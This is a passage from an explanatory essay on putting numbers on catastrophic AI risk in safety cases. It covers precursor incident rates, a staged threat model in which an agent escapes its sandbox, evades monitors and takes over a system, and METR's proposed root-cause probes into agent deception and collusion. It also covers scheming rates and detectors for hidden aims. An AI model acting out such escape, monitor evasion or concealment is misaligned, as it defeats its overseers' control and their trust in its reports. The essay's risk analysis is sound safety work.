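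One proposed solution is to reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but no cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm. Someone would still have to put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a separate limit on its probability.

### Counting milder incidents

If catastrophes are too rare to count, developers can count less serious events that might lead to one. The calculation is the same as for needless braking:

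catastrophes per year = precursors per year × P(catastrophe | precursor)

The first factor can be easy to measure. The 9 incidents in AISI's 43 runs give a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. That is precise enough to show that the model had a serious problem in this exercise.

The second factor, the chance that a precursor turns into a catastrophe, is much harder to bound. If there are ten precursors a year and the limit is one catastrophe in 10,000 years, that chance can be at most 1 in 100,000. Confirming this from experience would take about 300,000 precursors without a catastrophe.

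Developers could divide the path to a catastrophe into stages and test each one. Suppose an agent would have to escape its sandbox, avoid the monitors and take over an important system, and each barrier lets through 1 attempt in 50. If the barriers fail independently, 1 attempt in 125,000 gets through all three, and 150 attempts on each barrier without a success would be enough to test it. But a model that can defeat one barrier is probably better than average at defeating the others. The developer would therefore need to test the whole sequence with the most capable model available, or justify a limit on how strongly the failures are correlated.

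The cause of the precursor also matters. An agent that breaks rules to score well on an exercise may have no reason to go further, while one that breaks them to avoid human control might. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether an agent tried to deceive people, whether copies colluded, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and what training caused the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

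Fewer precursors could mean that models have become safer or better at hiding what they do. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. If that is right, a developer that relied on precursors would lower its estimate of the risk just as the risk was rising. To prevent this, it would need to measure what share of incidents it detects, for example by planting artificial ones, and repeat the measurement for each new model.

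### Arguments with a stated confidence

A safety case can combine test results with other evidence, such as how the developer trained the model and who has access to it. Feakins and colleagues think current safety cases for frontier AI use too little of this other evidence. In most of them, developers concentrate on the decision to release a model, and treat it as safe because they couldn't find anything wrong with it. They point out that the safety case for an aircraft rests on engineering decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of it. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to start before training and continue until the model's retirement.

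This could reduce the need to start again with each model, because some evidence about training methods and monitoring would still apply to the next one.

Most existing analyses are qualitative. Feakins and colleagues give one numerical example, a training method that OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research used to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But the lower rate was measured in tests, so it has all the weaknesses of such rates, and it doesn't show how much harm the remaining cases would do. Their outline of a safety case gives no overall probability.

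To support a number, assessors would have to state how likely the argument is to be wrong:

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe | sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe | flawed)

Suppose they are 95% confident in the argument, and think that if it is flawed there is a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe within a year. The risk from a flawed argument alone is then 1 in 2,000, five times the limit of 1 in 10,000. They can't claim to meet the limit unless they are more than 99% confident in the argument.

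That is a demanding standard for a long argument. If all eight claims in Anthropic's August argument about misalignment were essential, and the doubts about them were independent, assessors would need to be about 99.9% sure of each. We have no record of similar claims to check whether people who are 99.9% sure are right 999 times in 1,000. Two separate arguments could reach the same overall confidence with weaker claims, but only if they didn't share an assumption, such as the model being unable to evade monitoring without leaving traces.

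### Evidence from inside the model

Examining a model's internal activity, as well as its behaviour in tests, might reveal what it would do in situations nobody has tested. This could avoid the need for billions of conversations and expose a model that behaves well only because it detects a test. Researchers already use internal signals to estimate rare failures and to look for test awareness, but neither use bounds hidden misalignment.

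To bound the chance that a model has a hidden aim, developers would need a detector with a known miss rate. Suppose they think there is a 1 in 100 chance that a new model has a hidden aim. If a detector that catches 90% of such models finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 takes a detector that catches 99%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 99%, researchers would have to try it on about 300 misaligned models without missing any.

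The starting figure of 1 in 100 would still be a judgement. Researchers would also have to create most of the 300 models deliberately, and a detector that finds every flaw they plant might miss one that arises in ordinary training.
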